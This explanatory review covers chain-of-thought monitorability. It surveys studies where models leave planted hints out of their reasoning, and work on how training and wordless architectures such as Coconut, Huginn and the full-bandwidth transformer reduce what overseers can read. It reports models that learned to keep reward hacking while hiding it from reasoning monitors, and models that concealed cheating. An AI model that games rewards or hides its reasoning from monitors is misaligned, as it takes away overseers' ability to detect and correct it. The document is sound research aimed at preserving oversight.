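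They describe four ways in which developers could lose this visibility. Models tend to reason in natural language because nearly all their earlier training relied on text that people wrote or judged, and much more reinforcement learning could weaken that tendency. Developers might also reward chains of thought for being short or inoffensive, which could teach a model to leave out what a monitor needs. DeepSeek had already done something similar with R1, whose safety reward judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. Training a model to give pleasant answers may also make its reasoning more pleasant, even if the reasoning is not rewarded directly, because the same weights produce both. Finally, a new architecture might reason at length in its activations, without needing to write anything down. In his talk, Korbak called this probably the most worrying of the four.

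In the paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning was harder to monitor. They do not ask companies to preserve readable reasoning in every case, because training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model much safer. They also do not recommend showing the reasoning to every user. Users could report problems, but a company whose customers read the reasoning would be under pressure to train it to look safe.

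## How much the written reasoning reveals, and what training does to it, 2023 to 2026

A model that reasons in words may still leave out information an overseer needs. Researchers have tested how often this happens by influencing models' answers in known ways and checking whether the reasoning showed the influence. They have also trained copies of the same model differently and compared what they write.

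### A cause left out

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* gives an invented example in which a model is given a maths problem and a prompt containing the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model tries to solve the problem but can't. It then writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which is 16, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23.

This reasoning is unfaithful, because the numbers came from the clue and not from a dream. But a reader who has never seen the clue can still tell that the model did not solve the problem, and can follow the arithmetic it did instead. The text is monitorable enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the model worked out its answer honestly.

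### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features, such as a suggested answer, to prompts. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the answers depended on the written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Both studies were done before companies released reasoning models.

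Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another was the answer itself, placed in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

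Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made models acknowledge using hints more often at first, but the improvement soon stopped. When training taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 other reasoning models, all open-weight (their developers publish the weights), using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These percentages are not very precise, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same responses in three ways.

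The visible answer reveals much less than the reasoning, so an overseer who sees only the answers loses a good deal of evidence. In a simple keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 analysis of the same data, found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of the cases where a hint had worked. The rate was 19.6 per cent for one model and 94.7 per cent for another.

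How a model receives information about the user also affects how much its reasoning reveals. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models for help with decisions such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They included information about the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Among the answers that followed those leanings, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

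All 15 models stated this less often when identically worded information came through a tool, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. AI agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put every hint in the user's message may make the agents' reasoning look more complete than it is.

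Researchers disagree about what such omissions prove. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique did so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the hint tests are too strict, because they assume that a network's computation can be neatly retold as a series of steps. Both points seem right. When the text doesn't mention a hint, an overseer can't take that as evidence that the hint had no effect, but the text may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

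### Clues that take work to understand

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies in August 2025. It pointed out that a model can take in a professor's opinion within a single forward pass, so there is little reason to expect the opinion to appear in the written reasoning. But the model needs that reasoning to use a clue that it has to work out.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The questions were maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, and they required numerical answers so that the model couldn't guess from a list. METR had each model interpret the clues without any written reasoning. If a model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1 per cent or less, METR counted that clue as requiring a chain of thought.

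Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and an open Qwen model produced 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. Only three runs plausibly contained neither the model's steps nor an admission that it had used a clue. The models still often failed to mention the clue itself, even when it was complex.

METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that had not. It caught about 99 per cent of the runs that had used a clue even when the clue was simple enough for the tested model to understand without written reasoning.

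This is strong evidence that unfaithful text can be very informative, though the experiment was somewhat artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledged that this prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often. Using a clue is also only a stand-in for the behaviour overseers worry about, such as sabotage.

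False alarms could be a problem. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 runs involve sabotage and its monitor is as accurate as this detector. The monitor would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 harmless runs. Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms may be acceptable where a developer can easily have the model try again. Research has generally found that models have a harder time evading monitors when the task requires written reasoning.

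### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests models with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether a monitor can find the effect in the reasoning. Process tests check whether the monitor can find a valid route to a correct answer. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect something that the testers have established from the model's actions, such as cheating on a coding task that nobody could complete honestly.

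The score is roughly the share of cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that reading their reasoning worked better than watching only their actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, so developers can choose the small model for easier monitoring if they accept using more computation overall. The team also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, even at the scale of the leading models of the time, although Korbak and colleagues had worried that it would.

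Smaller experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training data. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, for 800 steps, rewarding only the answers and their format. The table shows the average change in a similar monitorability score from the start of training to its peak in the first 300 steps, and the change after that peak.

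| Training data | First 300 steps | Next 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects mixed | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains did not consistently coincide with improvements in ability. They were associated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with answers that depended more strongly on the reasoning. A monitor could therefore find more evidence in the reasoning even if the reasoning had no more influence on the answers.

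Intervention tests also leave some doubt about how much a monitor detects. Suppose a model chooses answer B 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 50 per cent of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least (50 − 20) / 50, or 60 per cent, of the B answers in the hinted runs. The model might have given the other 40 per cent anyway, and nobody can tell which B answers the hint caused.

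Suppose the monitor flags 54 per cent of these B answers as influenced by the hint. If the hint caused every flagged answer, the monitor catches 0.54 / 0.60, or 90 per cent, of the answers the hint caused. If the flagged answers include all those the hint did not cause, it catches only (0.54 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 23 per cent.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the true rate lies between these limits and that OpenAI's measure of sensitivity gives the upper one. The limits are equal if the model never gives the target answer without the hint. Otherwise, a higher score on an intervention test does not prove that the monitor has become better at detecting the hint's effect.

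### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known example of training that makes a chain of thought harder to monitor. A monitor that read a model's reasoning was better at catching reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the team penalised reasoning that revealed reward hacking, the model learned to keep doing it without revealing its intention. The training left the architecture unchanged but made the written reasoning much less useful to an overseer.

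If developers try to avoid this by scoring only the final output, the reasoning still isn't fully protected, as Jacob Drori and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (November 2025). A coding model that loses reward whenever its final message mentions cheating may also stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this effect.

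The penalty can also affect the reasoning in another way. A model that writes about cheating in its reasoning is more likely to mention cheating in its message and lose reward, so training makes such reasoning rarer, even if the model cheats just as often. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls both effects "feedback spillover" and says it is unclear whether they could lead a model to encode its reasoning. Drori and colleagues also reported two countermeasures that gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than ordinary training.

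Training may still put some pressure on the written reasoning even if no reward depends on its text. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers use chains of thought to find and repair flaws in their training tasks. Over several rounds of repair, the remaining flaws would tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning it in their reasoning.

In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to avoid, where they can, training chains of thought to "look nice". Like Korbak and colleagues, it did not recommend that companies publish the reasoning or rule out training it directly.

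### Paying for fewer words

Developers have a financial reason to shorten the reasoning, since they pay for the computation behind every token. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training models to write less. One method cut off every response at a fixed length. Another set a target number of tokens and penalised the model for missing it. The last gave correct responses a higher reward if they were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The team applied these methods to three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, in 15 combinations of model, method and length.

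To measure faithfulness, they had other language models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its original reasoning:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 60 to 72 per cent, the gain is 0.12 out of a possible 0.40, or 30 per cent. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In one model, cutting the reasoning by about 70 per cent reduced the gain from 38 to 21 per cent. But another model wrote 65 per cent less and its gain rose slightly, so shorter reasoning is not always less faithful.

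Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1 per cent of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning had become a poor guide to what it would predict, and the gain on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

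Monitorability held up better. No model's score fell by more than 0.08 when the monitor had to detect the influence of the user's views. The team also gave the models medical questions with misleading remarks, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. On these questions, the tightest length limit reduced all three models' scores by more than 0.2, in one case from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened chains no longer mentioned the remark. In others, the model cited the remark as agreeing with its own diagnosis, so the monitor had no reason to suspect that the remark had influenced the answer.

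The drop depended on how much training had shortened a model's usual reasoning, not on how many tokens remained, so it is hard to set one safe length for every model.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found a modest loss in a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Another language model rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the necessary reasoning and whether a person could understand them. The combined score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps of training with a length penalty, and to 3.480 after 200.

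### Text that stops making sense

A reward for correct answers also does nothing to keep the words in their ordinary meanings. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a version of this mathematically. They define a model's drift as the average, over many prompts, of

Σ P(text) × log [P(text) / M(text)]

where P is the probability that people would produce a given text and M is the probability that the model would. The text includes both the reasoning and the answer. If a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples, its drift has an upper limit. If the reward depends only on the answer, there is no limit, because any string of words earns full reward as long as the right answer follows.

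Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift caps the reward a model can reach, though they have not yet tested this theorem experimentally. They conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to keep improving their models. That conclusion seems too strong, because their measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that was never wrong would have infinite drift by this definition, even if it reasoned in perfect English. They argue that if a model reached right answers through the reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, its words must have changed meaning. But the model might use words in their ordinary sense and reason better than people do.

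Their experiments tested whether drift happens. They trained three small models on school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions. Other language models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For two of the three trained models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

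The third model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs mainly when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task. If so, drift is most likely on the problems where developers most want progress. Separately trained copies of the two drifting models were also worse at following each other's reasoning, so one copy may not be a good interpreter of another.

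There are signs of drift in much larger models. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found lines such as "Ear illusions" in its reasoning. In 2025 Arun Jose found illegible passages within otherwise sensible chains from leading models. Removing them made the models perform considerably worse, so the passages seem to have been useful to the models. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models also mix languages more as tasks get harder, though they usually answer in the user's language. Language mixing is less serious, because a monitor can translate ordinary Chinese but not a word whose meaning has changed.

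A chain of thought can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't mean what it appears to mean. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports an experiment with transformers trained from scratch on problems paired with a formal solver's steps. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on the correct steps. However, these models had never learned ordinary language, so they lacked the habit that keeps most chains of thought readable.

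### Training models to reveal more

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on other subjects and then on following instructions. Its best monitorability score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the second stage. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how hints and other interventions affected them, which generally raised the upper and lower limits on their scores. In one test, however, the upper limit rose by 12 points while the lower limit fell by 6, so it is unclear whether the monitor was catching more of the hint's effects.

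Anwar and colleagues tried a reward that does not involve a monitor. The model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same question, and the reward for each is

log P(output after its own reasoning) − log (average P(output after each of the chains))

divided by the length of the output. A chain that could lead equally well to any of the outputs earns about zero, while one that points clearly to its own output earns more. The model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, so a penalty discourages it from changing which outputs follow a given chain.

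When Anwar and colleagues applied this method to the version of GPT-OSS-120B with shortened reasoning, it recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80.2 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 23.6 per cent of the lost monitorability. They also applied it to a smaller model that had learned to conceal cheating from a monitor, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent.

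A text-based design gives overseers an advantage on tasks that need long reasoning, but it is not enough to keep that reasoning readable. The same network can write a clear account, a misleading one or partial gibberish, depending on how developers reward it. Developers would need to test its reasoning again after each major stage of training, including stages that never score the reasoning directly.

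## Architectures that reason without words, 2024 to 2026

A transformer has to write something down to reason at length, however badly its developer trains it. Since late 2024, researchers have built language models that can instead carry intermediate results forward as lists of numbers. This lets the models compute more but leaves an overseer less to read.

### Feeding the last state back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, introduced one of the best-known of these designs in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They argued that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent while a few need difficult planning, yet a transformer uses nearly the same computation on each. They also cited brain scans in which language regions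 stay largely inactive while people reason.

An ordinary model ends each pass with a list of numbers, h, at the latest position, known as the last hidden state. It uses h to choose a token, then looks up that token's own list of numbers, its embedding, as the next input. Coconut leaves out the token:

ordinary model: next input = embedding(token chosen using h)

Coconut: next input = h

Hao and colleagues call an h that the model reuses in this way a continuous thought. One special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to writing. Because h goes from the top of the network straight to the bottom, each continuous thought extends the line of reasoning by another full pass through the layers. A 60-layer Coconut model could carry out a line of reasoning 600 layers long by using nine continuous thoughts in place of nine written tokens.

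A pretrained model has never received h as an input, so the team taught it in stages. Training began with ordinary worked solutions. The next stage replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, the stage after that replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. The team scored the model only on predicting the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts had to help with that prediction but didn't need to match the words they replaced.

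The team ran all its experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and ProsQA, a logic test the team invented.

| What the model does before answering | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Uses continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Reads meaningless "pause" tokens, after the same staged training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
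| Nothing, after the same staged training | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Nothing, after training on answers alone | 16.5 | 76.7 |

A ProsQA question describes a web of made-up categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and asks which of two categories Alex belongs to. A model that reasons in words tends to commit to one branch and get stuck. Coconut seemed to keep several branches open. In one example, when the researchers made the model switch to words after one continuous thought, its most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two continuous thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch.

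Continuous thoughts look less important in the table than in this example. On ProsQA, the staged training alone raised accuracy to 95.5 per cent, so continuous thoughts can explain very little of the advantage over written reasoning. They did help on GSM8K, where Coconut beat both of the other models with staged training but did worse than a model that wrote its steps. Coconut took less compute than written reasoning on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, it used about 8 tokens or continuous thoughts per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning.

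Training is the most computationally demanding part because each continuous thought depends on the one before, so the network can't process them in parallel as it does the tokens of a worked solution. A training example with six continuous thoughts therefore takes seven consecutive passes through the network. The method also needed written reasoning to learn from. Models that skipped to the last stage of training did no better than models trained without any reasoning steps.

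Researchers have since tried Coconut on somewhat larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces it on a model with 4 billion weights, alongside a related method called CODI. In CODI, a student model learns to give the right answer and to match its activations at particular steps of the solution to those of a teacher model that reasons in words.

### Looping the middle layers

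A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, repeats some of its layers before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights. It computes the scores for the next token as follows:

e = P(text)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r

scores = C(s_r)

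P is a pair of layers that turns the text into numbers, e. R is a block of four layers that the model runs r times, each time on the block's previous output and e. C is a pair of layers that turns the final state into scores. With 32 loops, the text goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

People find square roots by hand in a similar way. To find the square root of 10, one can start by guessing 3, then repeatedly average the guess with 10 divided by the guess. This gives 3.1667 and then 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Every step applies the same rule, which needs the original number, 10, as well as the current guess. Huginn receives e again in every loop for much the same reason.

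Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would learn to work with any number. To save memory, they adjusted the weights of the looped block using only the last eight loops. Their first two attempts failed. In one, the model soon produced the same internal state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the results of earlier loops, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third attempt succeeded after the team changed how the network rescales its numbers and lowered the learning rate.

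The finished model scored higher when it ran more loops. On an easy set of school science questions, it scored 57.2 per cent with 4 loops, 66.1 with 8, 68.4 with 16 and 69.9 with 32. On GSM8K, where it also wrote out its reasoning, it scored zero with one loop and 34.8 per cent with 32. Users can also let the model stop looping once its predictions settle. With this setting, it used about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

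It is harder to say whether looping was a good use of computing power. Huginn scored about five times as high on GSM8K as a version without loops trained on the same amount of text, but looping also used far more computation. The team estimated that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. It performed roughly as well on general tests as the first OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. OLMo was trained on about three times as much text, so Huginn took perhaps one and a half times as much computation in total. Huginn did much better than OLMo at mathematics, but the team had filled its training data with mathematics and code. They also described the run as an academic project with a largely untested mixture of data, so a company could probably do better.

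Loops also make a model slower to use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds a run through the repeated layers, and that the standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop. With 32 loops, the cache for those layers is 32 times as large. But *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) emphasises that loops, unlike written reasoning, don't lengthen the text the model has to read back.

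With loops alone, Huginn can do only a limited amount of silent reasoning. Arike (2025) explains in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* that a result can only move up the stack, as in an ordinary transformer, so after at most 132 layers it has to become a token to get any further. But Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could also start its loops from the final state of the previous token, with no extra training. This saved one or two loops per token and opened a path from the top of the network back to the bottom. Arike considered this technique by far the most concerning part of the work, though the benchmark runs apparently did not use it.

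A memory-saving option may have the same effect. The team let loops share space in the cache. If the cache has room for 16 loops, the seventeenth overwrites what the first stored. At the next token, the first loop then reads what the seventeenth loop stored at earlier tokens. An engineer could turn this option on to save memory without intending to change how much the model can work out silently.

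### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut replaces written tokens with hidden states. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the token and send the hidden state along with it. Their model writes ordinary text, and at every token it combines the last hidden state, h, with the embedding of the token it has just written, e:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

The model learns the matrices W_H and W_G in training. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. If W_H h is (2, −1) and the chosen token gives σ(W_G e) = (0.9, 0.1), the next input is (1.8, −0.1). The token thus determines how much of each part of the state gets through.

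If a 60-layer model of this kind computes a result at layer 50, it can use that result in the lower layers without writing it down. The result can travel up to layer 60 and re-enter at layer 1 with the next token, whatever that token is. The model could output "so the bank should" while continuing an unrelated calculation.

The only extra work during use is the two matrix multiplications, which make up less than 1 per cent of the computation in a pass. Training poses the same problem as it did for Coconut, because each state depends on the one before. The team approximated this chain of states with a few passes over the whole text. The first pass is ordinary. Before the second, the software moves every hidden state one position to the right and combines it with the token there. The network then processes all positions at once again. A third pass repeats this with the states from the second.

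With three passes during training, a state can influence the input at most two tokens later, but in use the chain may run for thousands of tokens. A model trained with only one and two passes became unstable over longer chains. When just 3 per cent of the training batches used three passes, the model stayed stable even after 1,000 rounds of feedback. The team doesn't know exactly why three passes are enough.

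They trained models with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. In the cheaper of the two largest runs, 75 per cent of batches had one pass, 22 per cent had two and 3 per cent had three. The average number of passes was therefore

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

so the run took about 1.28 times the usual computation. The table compares it with ordinary transformers after all the models had learned to follow instructions. The last two tests are of programming.

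| Test | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Same model, reading the prompt twice | Ordinary, 400 billion | Ordinary, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.6 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the method improves a model overall about as much as training on 1.5 times as many tokens would. Training this way takes 1.28 to 1.5 times the computation, so the method saves little or no computation in training. But a developer gets a better model from the same text and pays almost nothing extra each time someone uses the model. That could matter a lot to companies running short of high-quality text or spending heavily on answering users.

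The model also tended to write shorter reasoning, which is expected if it can keep some intermediate results in its hidden state. The effect was clearest before instruction tuning, when the researchers gave the model no worked examples. It was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples came from ordinary models that had to write everything out. Further training on the model's own reasoning might restore the shorter style, but the researchers haven't tried it.

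Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chains of thought harder to monitor, but two of their results might help an overseer a little. The same weights work with the feedback switched off and then score about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same text, so a developer could turn the feedback off for sensitive work and lose only the improvement. An investigator with only a saved transcript could recover most of the hidden states by running a few passes over the text, but would still have to interpret them. In a test on four maths solutions, three passes reproduced the stored keys and values to within about 1.2 per cent, and the model's preferred next token was the same 99.88 per cent of the time.

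Several other groups published similar designs in 2026, mostly at a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues saw no reason to expect their own design to work better than the others.

### How much wider the channel is

A model that picks one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 passes on at most

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits

which is as much as the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, nominally holds

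2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

or about 1,900 times as much. The true ratio must be lower. Neighbouring hidden states have much in common, many of the bits are rounding noise, and a network can't make separate use of every one. But even a hundredth of the nominal figure would be nearly 20 times what a token can carry.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in a reply to Arike, objected that this comparison is unfair because an ordinary transformer also keeps a huge cache. If each of 60 layers stores a key and a value of 2,048 numbers, the cache grows by about 3.9 million bits with every token. Later passes can search all of this, though only from higher layers. Written reasoning can also grow with the problem, while a single hidden state has a fixed size. A model that has to compare a thousand intermediate results might do better with a long text and its cache than with one list of 2,048 numbers. The full-bandwidth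 transformer avoids this objection because it keeps the text and the cache too.

The 17 bits matter to an overseer because she can see all of them. In an ordinary transformer, everything that returns to the first layer is in the transcript. In the newer designs, a result can return to the first layer many times without appearing in the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, and Sheffield and colleagues added a standard for what counts as readable. Roughly, a step must produce text, and the model must have started from pretraining on human language.

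### Drafts, invented symbols and private memories

Text diffusion models such as Steerling-8B can fill in their masked tokens in any order, over many rounds. An overseer can save the partly finished drafts, but they may be hard to follow as an argument because the model can fill in its conclusion before its reasons. Other diffusion models never produce readable drafts. Hao and colleagues mention work on models that refine a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a whole sentence, and only then turn it into words.

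A model can also reason with invented symbols instead of words. The pause tokens in the Coconut experiments are the simplest case. They give the network more positions to compute at, but since they are always the same, they can't carry a result from one step to the next. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models that go further and use a set of new symbols as shorthand. Such a symbol carries no more information than a word, and an overseer can record every one the model uses. But the model hasn't previously used the symbol in a particular sense, so the natural-language prior doesn't help the overseer work out what it means. The overseer would have to compile a dictionary from examples, and further training could change the meanings.

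AI agents that work for days need to store what they learn, and at present they mostly do this by writing notes. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat memory as a separate source of evidence. For example, an overseer can look through an agent's notes for the reason it stopped contacting a supplier. In a summary of the report, Taylor warns that future systems might instead store memories as vectors (lists of numbers). Research models have done something similar since at least 2022, passing a few vectors from one section of a long text to the next.

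Taylor also warns that developers might keep updating a model's weights between sessions. The agent would then have no separate record of its experience for anyone to inspect. Every audit would also become out of date, because each update would make the network slightly different from the one the auditors had tested.

Agents could send each other activations too. In 2023 Chau Pham and colleagues had language models debate by exchanging embeddings instead of words. Such messages can convey more than a sentence does, such as that the sender assigned similar probabilities to two answers. If a company's agents used them to divide up a task, an overseer could read what each agent wrote for users but not how the agents had agreed to share the work.

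### What each kind of reasoning does best

Theory gives some reason to expect developers to want such designs. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) describe a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. They prove that a chain of thought can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of calculations, while Coconut and looped transformers can solve it in a number proportional to the length of the longest sequence in which each calculation needs the result of the one before.

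A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches but only 6 rounds. A model that writes down the winner of each match takes 63 steps, while one that reasons in activations could finish in 6, because its state can hold the results of a whole round at once. The network has to be large enough for all the matches, and Xu and Sato let it grow with the problem. Each loop also does more arithmetic than writing one token, though they argue that the two take about the same time on modern chips. The advantage disappears for problems such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the one before.

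Xu and Sato also prove a result that favours written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing picks each token partly at random, so it can generate many random examples and use them to make an estimate. For instance, it is usually impractical to count exactly how many ways a large map can be coloured so that no two neighbouring countries match, but random sampling can give a good approximation in some cases. The wordless models in the proof have no source of randomness, so they can't make estimates this way.

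These theorems compare pure forms of each method. Huginn and the full-bandwidth transformer reason in activations and also pick tokens at random, so they could in principle have both advantages. If companies adopt wordless reasoning, a mixed design like these seems more likely than one with no written reasoning. Overseers would still have a chain of thought to read, but they would know less about what it leaves out.

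### Whether the training cost will keep such designs out

Arike's main reason for doubt in 2025 was that expressive networks have always been hard to train in parallel, as the recurrent networks before 2017 were. He expected developers to care more about efficient training than about expressiveness, though he thought they might eventually give up some efficiency for it. Huginn avoids the problem because it loops at each position without waiting for the previous token. But Arike suspected that its training shortcut would limit what it could learn. If only the last eight loops affect the weights of the looped block, training can't easily reward a plan that begins in the first loop.

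The full-bandwidth transformer is the best evidence so far that this obstacle is smaller than it looked, since training with at most three parallel passes was enough to keep the feedback stable for 1,000 rounds. The obstacle is also smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. But developers often generate attempts with one version of a model and use them to train another, whose hidden states would differ, and Wang and colleagues expect this to complicate training. They suggest ways to approximate those states but have not yet used them in training.

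### Whether a larger ordinary model would do better

A developer who can afford to train a looped model could spend the same money on a bigger ordinary one. Nostalgebraist raised this objection in 2025 and saw little evidence either way in the papers that Arike had reviewed. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) makes the objection more precise. Looping a whole model four times multiplies the computation for each training token by about four, so a looped model with 2.6 billion weights should be compared with an ordinary one with about 10.4 billion. The paper proposes a training recipe meant to let looped models compete when both kinds use the same amount of computation, and acknowledges that without it larger ordinary models can win.

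By the same rule, a comparison model for Huginn would have 112 billion weights, not the 32 billion that Geiping and colleagues give. The rule overstates Huginn's compute, because only about 1.5 billion of its weights are in the loop and its training shortcut reduces the compute further. Even a 32-billion-weight model would be a demanding comparison.

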